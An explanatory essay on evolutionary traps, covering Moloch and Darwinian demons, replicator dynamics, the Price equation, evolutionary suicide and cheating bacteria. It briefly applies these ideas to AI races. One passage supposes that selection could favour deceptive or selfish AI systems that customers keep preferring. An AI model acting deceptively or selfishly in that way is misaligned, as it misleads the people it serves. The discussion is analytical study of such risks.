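# Evolutionary traps: how competition can select for outcomes nobody wants, and the application to AI races and future agents

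## What an evolutionary trap is

Competition can push a whole group into behaviour that every member would rather avoid. Scott Alexander's blog post *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) gives the example of a thousand fish farms on one lake. In clean water each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so none of them earns anything when all thousand pollute. A filter that removes the waste costs $300 a month to run, so each farm earns $700 if they all use one. If one owner then switches his filter off, he saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others see his profits and do the same. Each owner gains $299 by switching off, however many have already done so, and eventually all the farms earn nothing again. No owner can profitably reverse this alone, because restarting one filter would cost him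 $300 a month and recover only $1.

The fish farms are in an evolutionary trap, a process in which selection spreads a trait that makes the whole population, or those it affects, worse off. The trait here is running without a filter. Alexander calls this situation a multipolar trap, in which several independent competitors each sacrifice something they value because rivals outcompete anyone who holds on to it. The word "evolutionary" adds that the trait spreads through selection, which can happen even if no owner ever changes their mind about filters. A farm without one would still have more money each month to spend on new ponds, and over the years more and more of the lake's fish would come from farms like it. Persuading individual owners might help if the problem were their reasoning, but it would help little in this case.

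Several writers fear that AI development is heading into traps of this kind. Their argument depends on whether companies and software can evolve in more than a metaphorical sense.

### When natural selection applies

Natural selection is change in a population because variants with some heritable traits leave more copies than others. The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument for it to three conditions:

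1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

When all three conditions hold, the population will change. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) pointed out that the heredity condition is slightly wrong, because the trait has to be inherited, rather than reproductive success itself. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects anyone's success. Lewontin's later versions state the condition in terms of the trait.

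The conditions for selection are broad. Lewontin noted that inheritance can run through culture as well as genes. Selection also doesn't require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat will undergo selection if one divides faster. By the same reasoning, an industry can evolve while every firm in it is growing, as long as some grow faster. Selection doesn't even need organisms. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues supplied bare RNA molecules with building blocks and a copying enzyme. With an inhibitor present, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the inhibitor, both took one minute.

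Companies can meet the conditions too. Kristian Rönn, in *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, an online summary of his own book, uses the example of social media. Platforms differ in their features, and some features, such as the infinite scroll that keeps loading new material as the user moves down the page, hold people's attention. Rival platforms adopt these features to stay relevant, until the whole industry has them. The practice multiplies because rivals copy it, although the platforms themselves have no offspring. This copying matters because, on Godfrey-Smith's account, deaths alone make up only part of natural selection. A recession that puts weak firms out of business removes variants but doesn't multiply any, so the process is incomplete unless somebody copies the survivors.

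In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks uses the history of web browsers as an example of evolution in software. Early browsers such as Mosaic and Netscape Navigator displayed static pages. Later ones such as Chrome offered tabs, video and pop-up blocking, and users downloaded them instead. Internet Explorer lost its users as it failed to keep up with changes in the web, even though it was backed by a monopolist, Microsoft. Microsoft issued the final version in 2022, and its replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Hendrycks calls the heredity condition "retention", and it requires only that each version resemble the one before.

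Engineers design browsers on purpose, but Godfrey-Smith doesn't think this rules out natural selection. Variation need not be random, and biology has no theoretical use for a sharp line between natural and artificial selection, since much of the selection in both happens through preference and choice. But he grants that where variation is directed, natural selection may explain less of the result. This concession matters a lot for AI, because if designers foresee and choose most of what a system does, we can infer little about how AI systems will turn out from the fact that they vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates.

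So the conditions are better for testing whether selection can occur than for predicting what it will produce. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) describes them as a generally accepted summary, though biologists still disagree, mostly about genetic drift, the random fluctuation of a type's frequency. Lewontin later called them necessary as well as sufficient, in a 1985 passage that *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes. If he was right, removing any one of them stops selection. The conditions don't determine how strong selection is. Lewontin complained in 1970 that biologists had plenty of theory about selection on units other than the individual organism, but almost no direct evidence for it.

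### Fitness and welfare

Fitness is the rate at which a variant is copied or grows relative to its rivals. A fit variant need not be happy, useful or good. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) gives the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The pathogen would have proven fitter than the mammals, but that would not make the outcome good.

Competition often serves people. Rönn accepts Adam Smith's point that firms pursuing profit end up making what others want, and he credits markets with lifting billions out of poverty. Alexander also accepts that competition can serve people, but he shows how easily it can stop doing so. A coffee plantation can't let its coffee get too bad, or its customers will leave. But suppose the plantations discover a pesticide that raises yields and makes customers ill, and the customers don't know. Competition then favors the plantations that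 use it, because they can sell more coffee even though it harms their customers. Hendrycks makes the general point that a product can spread because it is useful to its user or because it only appears useful.

The gap can arise even when buyers know what they are buying. Rönn cites a 2016 study in *Science* in which most people agreed that self-driving cars should protect everyone's welfare, including that of pedestrians, even at the expense of the people inside. The same people were three times less likely to buy a car that worked this way, so the cars that would sell differ from the ones people approve of.

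Selection within an organism can favour something that kills the organism. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal self-copying particle inside the cell multiplies at the expense of the normal kind. Moulds that contain only the abnormal particle die. Selection among particles favours the mutant even though selection among moulds opposes it, so no single measure of fitness captures both.

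Fitness also depends on the environment, as the RNA mutant's advantage depended on the inhibitor. Bostrom finds this hopeful because laws, institutions and other people's attitudes partly determine which types do well. A society that dislikes what its competition rewards can therefore try to reward something else.

### From Bostrom to Rönn

Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, was circulating a draft of his paper by May 2001. He argued against what he called the Panglossian view, the belief that because evolution has so far produced minds, knowledge and rising prosperity, it will continue to lead somewhere good. His scenarios are set in a remote future of minds that run on computers, where competition eliminates consciousness or leaves nothing but joyless work. He saw no strong reason for or against treating these scenarios as the default, and wanted only to make readers less confident in the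 Panglossian view.

Alexander's essay, published on his blog Slate Star Codex on 30 July 2014, gave the idea its nickname, Moloch. Moloch is a god in the Hebrew Bible to whom worshippers sacrificed children, and Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Others have since adopted it. *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a 2025 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, traces the name's use in a paper about AI to Alexander, whom the paper cites.

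In the essay, Alexander finds the same pattern in arms races, sweatshops, tax competition, cancer and many other cases. Competitors for one thing can gain an advantage by giving up something else. Those who make the trade prosper, and the rest copy them or disappear. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but what they gave up is gone. In one example, rats on an island make art until the island fills up. One sect then stops making art to spend more time finding food, its members die slightly less often, and after enough generations no rat makes art.

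Alexander argues that the world still contains art because four things hold the process back: spare resources, physical limits on how far competitors can go, markets and elections that reward satisfying people, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken the first three, and he puts his hope in what he calls a Gardener, a power devoted to human values and strong enough to stand above the competition.

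The Nintil blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replied that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume people are wholly selfish, and that niceness would triumph if they were 95 per cent selfish instead of 100. This objection is fair where people choose how to act, but weaker where ruthless variants simply grow faster, unless the nicer ones slow that growth.

In 2023 Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, extended the argument from human societies to AI products. He used Lewontin's conditions to argue that natural selection may come to dominate AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour.

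The most recent of these works is a popular book, Rönn's *The Darwinian Trap* (2024). Rönn runs Normative, a sustainability accounting software company, and used to work at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford. He defines his central term, "Darwinian demons", as "selection pressures that drive short-sighted, goal-oriented behaviors" with widespread bad consequences over time. He intends the term to draw attention to the conditions that keep producing bad behaviour rather than to bad people. His examples from nature include cancer and algal blooms that strip the oxygen from the water. His social examples include tax havens, grade inflation and scientists who falsify results because their careers depend on publishing. He also describes the cod fishery of the Grand Banks, where overfishing was profitable for each participant in the short run but led to the collapse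 of the stock.

Rönn offers "multipolar trap", "race to the bottom", "tragedy of the commons", "social dilemma" and "Moloch" as alternative names for a single phenomenon. They do overlap, and the fish farms would fit most of them, but the differences matter to anyone trying to escape the trap. A tragedy of the commons needs only a shared resource and a private incentive, and herders could ruin a pasture in one season without anyone copying or inheriting anything. Cancer involves copying and inheritance but no incentives, because cells don't weigh options, so a treaty that might save the pasture would do nothing about a tumour. Gerrymandering, another of Rönn's examples, mainly hurts voters, while the politicians who use it to compete may do very well.

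### Two other meanings

Ecologists use "evolutionary trap" differently, to mean a response that served an animal well until its environment suddenly changed. Newly hatched sea turtles head for the brightest light, which for most of their history was the moon and led them to the sea. On a developed beach the brightest light may be a row of lamps, and the hatchlings crawl inland and die of exhaustion, dehydration or predation. Selection causes the harm on Alexander's lake, but competition between turtles plays no part in the harm here. If anything, selection works against it, since a hatchling that ignored the lamps would leave more descendants.

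Rönn uses "Darwinian demon" for real selection pressures, but the term has an older meaning in ecology, where it refers to an imaginary organism that maximises every component of fitness at once. It would breed from birth, produce unlimited offspring and never die. Ecologists use it to think about trade-offs, since real organisms that put more resources into one of these things have fewer left for the others.

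### Developers, AI systems and far-future agents

Writers on AI apply the trap argument at three levels, and evidence for it at one level does not carry over to the next.

Among AI developers, the competitors are companies and states, and they may sacrifice caution. Rönn sees China and the United States in such a race towards superintelligence, and compares it with the work at Los Alamos, where scientists believed they had to build the atomic bomb before Germany did. Whether the comparison holds depends on whether developers who spend less on safety get ahead and whether their rivals then do the same. What developers have done under pressure is direct evidence on both points.

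When the population is the AI systems themselves, selection depends on which ones people or other systems copy, modify and deploy. Competition could favour harmful traits among systems but not among developers, or the reverse. Conscientious companies might still spread a deceptive system if customers kept preferring it, while reckless companies might find that only docile systems sell. Evidence about which traits are favoured among systems therefore has to come from the systems and the choices of those who use them.

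Nobody can observe the agents of the far future, so the case for a trap among them rests on models and assumptions. The assumptions concern how fast such agents could copy themselves, whether the kinds of mind that people value would be efficient enough to survive, and whether any authority could limit the competition.

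## How selection can make every competitor worse off

Alexander doesn't give growth rates for farms with and without filters, so we can't calculate from his example how quickly those without filters would take over the lake. The calculation is easiest to follow with two kinds of firm.

Suppose an industry contains careful firms, which test their products thoroughly, and hasty firms, which skip the tests and sell sooner. Let x be the hasty firms' share of the market. Each quarter, careful firms grow by a factor of 1.20 − 0.30x and hasty firms by a factor of 1.30 − 0.30x. These figures are invented, and for now no firm changes type. Skipping the tests adds 0.10 to a firm's growth factor. The 0.30x term is the damage hasty firms do to the whole industry, perhaps because faulty products drive customers away. It reduces growth equally for both types of firm.

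### Replicator dynamics

Replicator dynamics is the rule that a type's share of a population rises when its fitness exceeds the population average. A firm's fitness here is its growth factor. The market average is 1.20 − 0.20x, so the hasty share after one period is

new x = x × (1.30 − 0.30x) / (1.20 − 0.20x)

The top of the fraction is larger than the bottom as long as any careful firms remain. Hasty firms therefore gain share in every period, whatever share they start with. If they start with 1% of the market, the industry develops like this:

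| Periods elapsed | Hasty share | Careful growth | Hasty growth | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| about 55 | 50% | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| about 63 | 67% | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| about 101 | 99% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After 20 periods, the hasty firms still hold less than 5% of the market, and average growth has slipped only to 1.19. Careful firms keep growing until hasty firms hold two thirds of the market, and then they begin to shrink. By the end, the hasty firms have taken over and the industry has stopped growing, whereas the careful firms grew by a fifth each period before haste spread.

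The continuous-time version of the rule, which *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* applies to cooperators and cheaters, shows the reason most clearly. A type's share, x, changes at a rate of x(1 − x) times the difference between the two types' fitness. Subtracting 1.20 − 0.30x from 1.30 − 0.30x cancels the damage and leaves 0.10. Harm that falls equally on both types therefore doesn't affect which one spreads, and haste would still take over if it did twice as much damage.

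*Density games* explains that when a type's fitness depends on who else is in the population, it changes as the population evolves. Selection can therefore favor the fitter type at every step and still leave the population less fit than it began. In the simplest picture of natural selection, by contrast, each type has a fixed fitness and the fittest one wins.

### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

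The Price equation separates the climbing from the shifting. George Price, a former chemist and science journalist, derived it while working on evolution in London. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives a short derivation. Give each firm a market share q, a trait value z and a relative fitness w, which is its growth factor divided by the market average, so that w averages 1. After one period the firm's share is qw and its trait is z + Δz. The new average of the trait is the sum of qw(z + Δz) over all firms, and the old average was the sum of qz. Subtracting the second from the first gives

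change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The first term, the covariance of fitness and the trait, is the part due to selection. It is positive when firms with more of the trait grow faster. The second term is the average change within firms, weighted by their fitness. It covers everything else, including changes in the firms' surroundings.

When hasty firms hold half the market, their growth factor is 1.15, that of careful firms is 1.05, and the average is 1.10. First, let z measure haste, with 1 for a hasty firm and 0 for a careful one. The covariance term is 0.023, and the second term is zero because no firm changes its habits. The hasty share therefore rises from 50% to 52.3%.

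Now let z be the growth factor. Every firm's growth factor is 0.05 above or below the average of 1.10, so the variance is 0.0025. Dividing the variance by the average gives a selection term of about 0.0023, the amount average growth would rise if nothing else changed. But the share of hasty firms also rises by 2.3 percentage points, which lowers every firm's growth factor by 0.30 × 0.0227, or about 0.0068. Average growth therefore falls by about 0.0045, from 1.1000 to 1.0955.

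The Price equation is true by definition, so none of this is a prediction from it. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. He replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. We have to supply the figure for how much damage haste does, but we can then use the equation to see how much of the change comes from selection and how much from the surroundings.

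The calculation seems to contradict the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. According to the theorem, fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Variance can't be negative, so the theorem seems to guarantee that a population never gets worse at surviving and reproducing. Fisher compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics, which may have encouraged this reading.

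But Fisher was describing only one of the two terms. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, showed that the theorem covers the change that natural selection causes directly, with the surroundings held as they were a moment before, which is 0.0023 in the example. Selection always improves a population's fit to conditions that have just passed, and Price concluded that mean fitness is "about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase". Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the version for separate generations, in which the gain is the variance divided by the mean. With fixed fitnesses and no mutation, that gain is the whole change and mean fitness rises steadily, but in this example the fitnesses aren't fixed.

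The theorem is confusing because Fisher counted so much as part of the environment. Frank and Slatkin (1992), in *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, point out that he included the make-up of the population. Selection produced the extra hasty firms, yet Fisher's accounting puts the harm they do under what he called deterioration of the environment. He knew that the total need not rise. He reasoned that if a species' average growth rate stayed above zero, it would overrun the world. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection*, notes that Fisher placed the theorem inside a larger model with terms for crowding and a worsening environment. Most biologists overlooked this, and Frank and Slatkin think they did so because they wanted a simple theory of the total change.

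Fisher's theorem disappointed Price once he understood it, because its standard of fitness changes from moment to moment. Frank and Slatkin think Fisher's division is useful for that reason, since it makes biologists ask how selection changes the environment. For anyone worried about traps, their view seems the better one.

A more recent paper, David Fisher and McAdam's *Indirect genetic effects clarify how traits can evolve* (2019), models the harm to competitors explicitly by treating an organism's effect on its rivals as a trait it can pass on. Selection lowers average fitness when successful types harm others more than they benefit themselves. In the example, the gain is 0.10 and the harm is 0.30. If the harm were only 0.05, haste would still spread, but average growth would rise to 1.25. If the harm were 0.10, haste would still take over the industry, and average growth would stay at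 1.20 throughout. Fisher and McAdam compare such cases to contests between stags, where weapons can keep improving although every fight still has one winner and one loser.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

We can also treat the growth factors as payoffs in a game between two firms. Against a careful rival, a careful firm gets 1.20 and a hasty firm gets 1.30. Against a hasty rival, a careful firm gets 0.90 and a hasty firm gets 1.00. Each firm therefore gets 0.10 more by being hasty, whatever its rival does, but both get less when both are hasty than when both are careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects questioned separately. Each suspect shortens his own sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would serve less time if both stayed silent than if both confessed.

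A small change in the numbers produces a very different problem. Suppose careful firms now grow by 1.30 − 0.40x and hasty firms by 1.20 − 0.10x. Haste still harms everyone, but it harms careful firms more, perhaps because they build on their suppliers' parts and depend on those suppliers having tested them. The payoffs of the two games compare as follows:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
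|---|---|---|
| Careful firm among careful firms | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| Hasty firm among careful firms | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Careful firm among hasty firms | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hasty firm among hasty firms | 1.00 | 1.10 |

In the second game, each strategy does better relative to the other as more firms adopt it. The growth factors are equal when x, the share of hasty firms, is one third. When 30% of firms are hasty, careful firms grow by a factor of 1.18 and hasty firms by 1.17, so haste dies out. At 40%, the factors are 1.14 and 1.16, so haste takes over. *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games* derives the general result that a coordination game under replicator dynamics has two stable outcomes with an unstable threshold between them. Its formula gives the same threshold for these payoffs, with two thirds of firms careful.

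An industry in the second game is much less likely to fall into the trap. A new hasty practice usually starts with a few firms, and at 1% of the market it would die out. It can take over only if something first raises its share above a third, such as a scandal that ruins several careful firms at once.

Getting out is easier too, because the penalty can be temporary. A regulator could cut hasty firms' growth by 0.25 until their share fell below one third, and care would keep spreading after the penalty ended. In the prisoner's dilemma, a smaller penalty of 0.15 would make haste decline, but it would have to be permanent. If the regulator cut the hasty share to 1% and then removed the penalty, haste would be back at half the market in about 55 periods.

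Promises also work differently in the two games. Suppose slightly more than two thirds of firms promise to be careful if enough others do the same. A firm that trusts the others has no reason to break its promise in the coordination game, but every firm has a reason to in the prisoner's dilemma. The more firms keep their word there, the more customers a firm can win by cheating.

Escaping the coordination trap can still be hard. A lone careful firm in a hasty market grows by 0.90 while its rivals grow by 1.10, a wider gap than in the prisoner's dilemma. Someone has to persuade more than two thirds of the market to switch to being careful at about the same time, and the first to switch will lose market share if the rest don't follow.

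Two other outcomes are possible when two types compete. One type may do better whatever its share of the population and also be better for everyone, in which case selection needs no correcting. Or each type may do better when it is rare, so selection maintains a mixture. Ronald Fisher explained the sex ratio this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, males have more grandchildren on average when females outnumber them, and females have more when males are more numerous, so the population settles at equal numbers.

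### Choice and replacement

So far the firms have not chosen their strategies. If their managers could choose, each would see that restraint loses in the prisoner's dilemma and might switch to haste. If they all switched at once, the market would turn hasty in one period instead of a hundred. A trap can work through choice, which requires players who compare their options, or through replacement, in which restrained competitors lose ground or go bankrupt whatever anyone intends.

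The classic account of replacement among firms is the economist Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Alchian argued that firms can't really maximise profits, because they don't know what each decision will bring. But they don't need to maximise profits to survive. They only need to make a profit, whether through reasoning or luck, and those that make losses disappear.

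He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one of the roads has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict where people will still be driving later, although none of the drivers knew. If the petrol supply moves to another road, the remaining traffic will be on that road instead, even though no driver has changed route.

He applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman surveyed says he doesn't adjust his workforce in response. Even if they are all telling the truth, firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the industry as a whole ends up using less labour. The same process explains how the industry in the example above abandons careful testing even though no individual firm does.

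Alchian wanted to show that economists could keep making predictions without assuming that businessmen were omniscient, not to warn about traps. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, credit him with anticipating behavioural economics. His argument matters here because nothing in it implies that the surviving firms will be good for anyone else.

Good intentions can achieve less under replacement than under choice. If the only danger is that managers will choose haste, a manager with scruples solves the problem for her own firm. Under replacement, her scruples only determine which firm shrinks. Even if firms that would never skip a test held nine tenths of the market, the remaining tenth would grow to half the market in about 26 periods.

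But replacement alone can be slow. If skipping tests gained a firm 0.01 instead of 0.10, hasty firms would need more than 500 periods to grow from 1% of the market to half. If each period is three months, that is over a century, and few industries or laws stay the same for that long. Alchian's survival test also requires only positive profits, not the highest possible profits, so a careful firm may survive for a long time with a shrinking share.

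Luck also makes it harder to tell why a firm succeeded. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses his lead. After ten years, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing, and the leaders would have stayed ahead by luck alone. By the same reasoning, the long success of a few hasty firms is weak evidence that haste caused it.

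Real firms also imitate each other, which falls somewhere between choice and replacement. Alchian expected managers under uncertainty to copy whatever successful firms have in common, often without knowing which part of it produced the success. He treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, and imperfect copying as one source of new variation. Imitation can spread a harmful practice much faster than the growth of the firms that use it, because rivals can adopt the practice as soon as they notice it. But it can also spread restraint, if the firms that look successful happen to be careful.

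### What a trap needs

A trap that works through replacement needs five conditions, and changing the example one condition at a time shows what each contributes.

1. The competitors must differ in ways that persist or get copied, as Lewontin's conditions require. If all firms were equally hasty, the covariance in the Price equation would be zero. If firms differed but took up their habits afresh each period, with a random 1% turning hasty, this period's hasty firms would grow larger and then mostly become careful again. The share would keep returning to about 1%. Traps that work through choice don't need this condition, since identical players can all make the same bad choice.

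2. Something that the competitors depend on must be scarce. Selection itself doesn't require this, as the bacteria in plentiful broth showed, but the harm usually travels through a shared resource that can run short, such as customers, clean water or public trust. With an unlimited supply, the 0.30x would vanish. Hasty firms would still gain share, but careful firms would grow by 1.20 for ever. Fisher and McAdam expect the same in nature: competitors do each other little harm while a population is far below what its habitat can support, and more as the habitat fills up.

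3. The harmful trait must bring a private gain. Without the 0.10, both types would grow at the same rate and the hasty share would change only by luck. If tests paid for themselves by preventing recalls, careful firms would grow faster and haste would disappear.

4. Others must bear most of the cost. If each hasty firm bore the whole 0.30 itself, it would grow by 1.00 against a careful firm's 1.20, and haste would die out. If haste cost nobody anything, it would spread and raise average growth to 1.30, which would be ordinary progress.

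5. The competitors must have no way out and nobody able to enforce restraint. Careful firms could escape if they found customers who insisted on tested products and could keep hasty firms out of that market. Among themselves they would grow by 1.20 again. (Separation of this kind also protects some populations in nature.) Enforcement can work even when nobody can leave, and it need not match the damage. A penalty of 0.11 on a hasty firm's growth is enough to reverse the direction of selection, although the harm is almost three times as large. It has to reach every hasty firm, however, because any that escape it keep their full advantage and will go on gaining share.

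## Populations harmed by their own adaptation, and what protects others

In the example of careful and hasty firms, the industry stopped growing once haste had taken over. If haste lowered everyone's growth by 0.40x instead of 0.30x, an entirely hasty industry would shrink by a tenth every quarter until nothing was left, even though hasty firms would have outgrown careful ones throughout. Biologists call the equivalent in nature evolutionary suicide, in which selection favours an adaptation that drives the population extinct.

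### Evolutionary suicide

The process starts when a mutant leaves more offspring than the residents and spreads. The more common the mutant becomes, the more it changes something the whole population depends on, such as the food supply. If the change passes a threshold, deaths outnumber births. By then the original type, which could have lived there indefinitely, is gone or too rare to recover.

Soil microbes make a good worked case. They can't absorb dead plant matter directly, so they release enzymes that break it down into dissolved carbon, which any cell nearby can take up. Abs, Leman and Ferrière (2020), in *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation*, modelled cells that put a fraction φ of the carbon they absorb into making enzymes and the rest into growth. In a single well-mixed site with no neighbours, a strain's growth rate is

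(1 − φ)A − m

where m is the death rate and A is how fast the strain would multiply, before deaths, if it made no enzymes. A depends on how much dissolved carbon the site contains, which is the same for every cell in it. Whatever that amount is, a strain that makes less enzyme grows faster.

If the residents put half their carbon into enzymes, a mutant that puts in 45% has 55% left for growth, compared with a resident's 50%, so it multiplies 10% faster. While it is rare, it lives off the residents' enzymes. Once it has replaced them, the site contains less enzyme, but a mutant that puts in 40% can now replace it in the same way. Production falls step by step until the remaining enzymes release too little carbon to make up for the cells that die. A strain that made no enzyme might starve wherever it displaced its suppliers, so conditions that keep it out may still let in a strain that makes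 slightly less than the residents.

Abs and colleagues also simulated single sites of about ten cells. Without mutation, the populations fluctuated but tended to last until the end. With mutation, most of the ten populations died out.

The end can come abruptly. Hin and de Roos (2019), in *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, modelled a predator whose young compete for food with the species that the adults eat. By eating these competitors, the adults leave more food for their own young. Selection then makes one stage of life better at feeding at the expense of the other, until the community flips to a state in which the competitors eat so much that young predators can't grow up. The predators die out and can't return. Because the flip is sudden, the population can look healthy shortly before it. (In the model, predators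 that also eat their own young can avoid this fate.)

A harmful type can also make a population shrink before taking it over. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Cancer Metabolism* models a tumour in which some cells use sugar fast and wastefully and release lactic acid. With one set of parameter values, the acid kills cells faster than they can grow once the wasteful type reaches about 10% of the population.

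### Cheating bacteria

The main laboratory evidence comes from *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium. When food runs out, its cells gather into mounds called fruiting bodies, where some turn into hardy spores. Certain mutants form spores poorly on their own but produce more than their share of the spores when mixed with normal cells. Biologists call these mutants cheaters, without implying that they intend to cheat.

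A cheater's advantage can be very large. In an experiment in *Mutation of rpoB Shifts the Nutrient Threshold Triggering Myxococcus Multicellular Development*, a cheater went from 1% of the cells at the start to about 25% of the live spores at the end, a 33-fold rise in its ratio to normal cells. If it kept that advantage for a second round, it would reach about 92% and have hardly any normal cells left to exploit. But the advantage usually shrinks as cheaters become more common, as *Inactivation of MexT in Pseudomonas aeruginosa PAO1 destabilizes cooperation* notes. This sometimes stops them from taking over completely.

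Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, mixed cheating strains with normal bacteria and took the mixtures through repeated cycles of starvation, spore formation and germination. Some cheaters persisted. Others became common enough to cause their own extinction, and cheaters could also drive the entire population extinct.

A population can sometimes recover from a crash. *Divergence of functional effects among bacterial sRNA paralogs* describes a population that collapsed because of cheaters. A new mutant then arose from the cheaters, with a change to a single letter of its DNA that restored its ability to form spores.

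Firm evidence of evolutionary suicide is rare outside models and the laboratory. Hin and de Roos remark that empirical researchers have given it little attention. It would also be hard to prove, because a researcher would have to show that selection favoured the trait and that the trait, rather than a drought or a new predator, killed a population that no longer exists. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, mentions large bodies in mammals, self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals as traits that may benefit individuals while making their species more likely to die out. He suggests only that biologists re-examine these cases with evolutionary suicide in mind.

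Laboratory experiments may also exaggerate the danger. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* suggests that, under some natural conditions, a period of poor nutrition before *Myxococcus* cells gather can reduce or prevent cheating.

### Breeding hens by the cage

Hens that share a cage peck each other, sometimes to death, and a hen may lay more eggs than her cagemates partly by injuring them. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a breeding programme, begun in 1982 with White Leghorns, that was meant to change this. Muir housed each father's family in one cage, then bred from all the hens in a cage or from none of them.

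Annual mortality in these cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, close to the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone. Egg production rose from 91 to 237 per hen housed, mostly because the hens lived longer. Most of the gain in survival had come by the third generation, which surprised Muir.

Muir's paper compared hens selected by whole cage with an unselected line, so his figures measure the benefit of selecting cages but not the harm of selecting individuals. Retellings often add another line, bred from the best individual layers, that became so aggressive within six generations that many hens died in attacks.

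A two-level version of the Price equation shows why the two methods can pull in opposite directions. Apply the basic equation to cages instead of hens. Its first term is then the covariance between a cage's fitness and its average trait, and its second term is the change inside the cages. Now apply the equation again to the hens inside each cage. If the chicks take after their mothers exactly, the result is

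change in average z = Cov(W, Z) + average of Cov(w, z) within cages

Here w and z are a hen's fitness and trait, and W and Z are the averages for her cage. All fitnesses are relative to the flock average.

In an invented example, two cages hold ten hens each, with two aggressive hens in the first and eight in the second. A gentle hen lays 200 eggs a year, minus 15 for every aggressive hen in her cage. An aggressive hen lays 20 more than each gentle hen in her cage. The first cage averages 174 eggs per hen and the second only 96, although aggressive hens lay more than gentle ones in both. If z is 1 for an aggressive hen and 0 for a gentle one, the average z across both cages is the share of hens that are aggressive, which starts at 50%.

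| Which hens breed | Between cages | Within cages | New aggressive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best layers, equally from each cage | 0 | +2.6 points | 52.6% |
| All the hens in a cage, more from better cages | −8.7 points | 0 | 41.3% |
| Every hen, in proportion to her eggs | −8.7 points | +2.4 points | 43.7% |
| The same, with four and six aggressive hens | −1.0 points | +3.6 points | 52.6% |

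If a breeder takes equal numbers of chicks from each cage, the cages are equally fit, and only competition between cagemates affects the result. Treating cagemates alike removes that competition, so only differences between cages matter. If nobody intervenes, the result depends on how the hens are distributed. Under the same rules, aggression declines in the second-to-last row but spreads in the last row, where the two cages are more alike.

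### Why cooperation is common

Kinship is one way to get groups that differ from each other. Reece, Pollitt and colleagues (2011), in *The Meaning of Death*, explain it with Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced in the 1960s. An act that costs an individual c and benefits others by b can spread if

rb > c

where r, the relatedness, measures how much more alike the individuals involved are than average.

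The rule gives the same answers for the invented hens. A gentle hen gives up 20 eggs and saves her cage 150, including her own share. Relatedness here is the fraction of the variation in aggression that lies between cages. It is 0.36 when the cages hold two and eight aggressive hens, and 0.04 when they hold four and six. Multiplying 150 by relatedness gives 54 in the first case and 6 in the second, so gentleness spreads only in the first, where the result is more than 20.

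Muir's hens shared their cages with relatives, so we can describe his result as kin selection or as selection between groups. Biologists have argued for decades about how often groups adapt as units. Reece and colleagues think this takes exceptional circumstances, because competition between individuals usually destroys whatever they could gain by cooperating. Clones are an exception because their relatedness is 1, so selection favours whatever is best for the group. Wild *Myxococcus* comes fairly close to this. *Hooray for social diversification*, in Science Trends, reports the sequencing of 120 bacteria from six natural fruiting bodies, each of which was a group of very close relatives.

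Spatial structure can keep relatives together even if they can't recognise each other. Abs and colleagues placed a hundred of their soil sites in a grid. Cells could colonise a neighbouring site only if it was empty or a small disturbance had killed its occupants, so different strains didn't mix. Some dissolved carbon leaked to neighbouring sites, but each strain lived largely on what its own enzymes released, and better-fed strains colonised more sites. Slowing the leak a hundredfold raised the share of carbon that cells evolved to put into enzymes from 2% to 20%. If strains could mix within sites, those that put slightly less carbon into enzymes would always spread and the population would die out, as it did in isolation.

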